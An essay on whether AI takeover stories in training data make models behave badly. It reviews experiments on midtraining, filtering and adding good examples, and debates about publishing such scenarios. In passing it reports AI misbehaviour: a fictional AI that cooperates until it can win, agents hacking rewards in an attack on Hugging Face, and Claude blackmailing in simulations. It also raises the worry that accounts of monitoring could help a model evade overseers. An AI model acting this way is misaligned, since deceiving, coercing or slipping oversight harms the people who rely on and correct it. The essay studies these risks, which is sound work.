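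U3 may be a worse influence than Clippy, who has little in common with a polite assistant. U3 cooperates until it can win, and a model trained on its story might likewise learn to help under one condition and do harm under another. Nobody has tested whether a takeover story has this effect.

### Whether the effect lasts

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a fair charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the two motives later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

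The second stage was then repeated with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a company that only asked its model about its values would have missed the change.

Baines and colleagues also cite an OpenAI study from March 2026 in which the effects of similar training tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. In the Anthropic experiment, Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects survived reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The results may differ because the later stages rewarded different things. Anthropic's rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Reinforcement learning on hard programming problems rewards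 success, and may teach a model to cut corners regardless of the documents it was trained on.

If this is right, takeover stories are unlikely to have been a major cause of the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were trying to get a high test score. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards.

The fragility that Baines and colleagues found is a problem for a company that relies on good stories, but it should apply to the influence of bad stories too. A little later training would probably overwrite a habit a model picked up from Clippy, provided the training included situations in which the habit showed. The habit could survive in situations the training didn't cover.

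### How much the forum stories could matter

None of these experiments tested the effect of short forum stories alone. Tice and colleagues filtered out news, research and films along with takeover fiction, and added documents that mixed many kinds of text. Anthropic's explanation concerns science fiction and internet text in general.

The forum stories probably make up a tiny share of training data. Clymer's story takes 29 minutes to read, so it is probably around 10,000 tokens long. If all 48 posts under LessWrong's tag for concrete stories about AI risk were that long, they would total about 480,000 tokens, or roughly one part in a million of the text that Tice and colleagues used. The bad examples in their experiment made up about one part in a hundred. Even if the web held a hundred copies of each post, the stories would reach only one part in ten thousand, and large companies train on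 far more text.

However, the number of stories may matter more than their share of the training data. The 100 harmful stories in *Story Imprinting* contained at most about 100,000 words, fewer than the 48 posts would contain. They had an effect because they came at the end of training, in a small set of similar texts. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed amount of text is enough to shape a model regardless of how much other text it is trained on.

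### Filtering, balancing and writing anyway

A developer could keep takeover stories out of the training data. In Tice and colleagues' tests on the covered topics, before post-training, filtering reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples without filtering reduced it to 9%, and doing both reduced it to 4%. Many of the good examples show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, and a model that has never read about such a choice may not recognise one.

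Models trained on examples of good AI behavior scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these helped much less than documents about specific dangers. They suspect that too much of a novel is plot and scenery. Anthropic had more success with stories that explained a character's reasons, though it used larger models and a different test.

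Filtering makes more sense for Turner's other concern, that a model might learn how to avoid its overseers. A hostile model could use a detailed account of how a company monitors its models, whatever the moral of the text. Turner also suggested ways to keep the texts but limit their influence. A developer could label them in training and later ask the model for behaviour unlike that in the labelled texts, or confine what the model learns from them to a part of the network that the developer can remove.

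Writers could also keep some stories private. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the EA Forum, recommends this only for threats that are highly novel, non-obvious, or particularly catastrophic, and otherwise favours open discussion. Most takeover stories would be fine to publish by that standard, since Gwern drew on published research and mirror life had appeared in *Science* before it appeared in Clymer's story. Forums could also block the programs that collect text for AI companies, but they could not remove copies elsewhere, such as the version of Clymer's story on X.

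The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has defended writing such scenarios openly. It thinks one more story makes little difference, and that getting people to consider the future of AI does more good than the story does harm. If experiments showed a serious problem, the group would want companies to clean their training data, which it considers more practical than asking everyone to stop discussing the subject. It also argues that if bad stories can make models worse, good ones can make them better, and it planned a version of its scenario in which the AIs are well aligned.

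Claude's behaviour in the blackmail simulations looked a good deal like a film villain's, and Anthropic has since attributed it to pretraining. This is evidence against the group's weakest argument, which is that post-training must matter much more than anything a model reads earlier because Claude mostly doesn't behave like a film villain. One reader of the group's article objected that a model could fall back on the characters it had read about in situations post-training had not prepared it for. The group concedes that a future AI might identify with the AI in its scenario if the predictions proved eerily accurate.

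Its last argument is that nobody should switch on a superintelligence whose behaviour depends on odd details of its training data. The group compares this to getting into a self-driving car that chooses its destination from the sum of all human writing, and then begging people not to write about Death Valley. This is a fair criticism of a company that builds such an AI. It is less comforting if the company goes ahead anyway, as U3's makers do, but the company could still remove the stories from its training data far more easily than thousands of writers could agree not to publish them.
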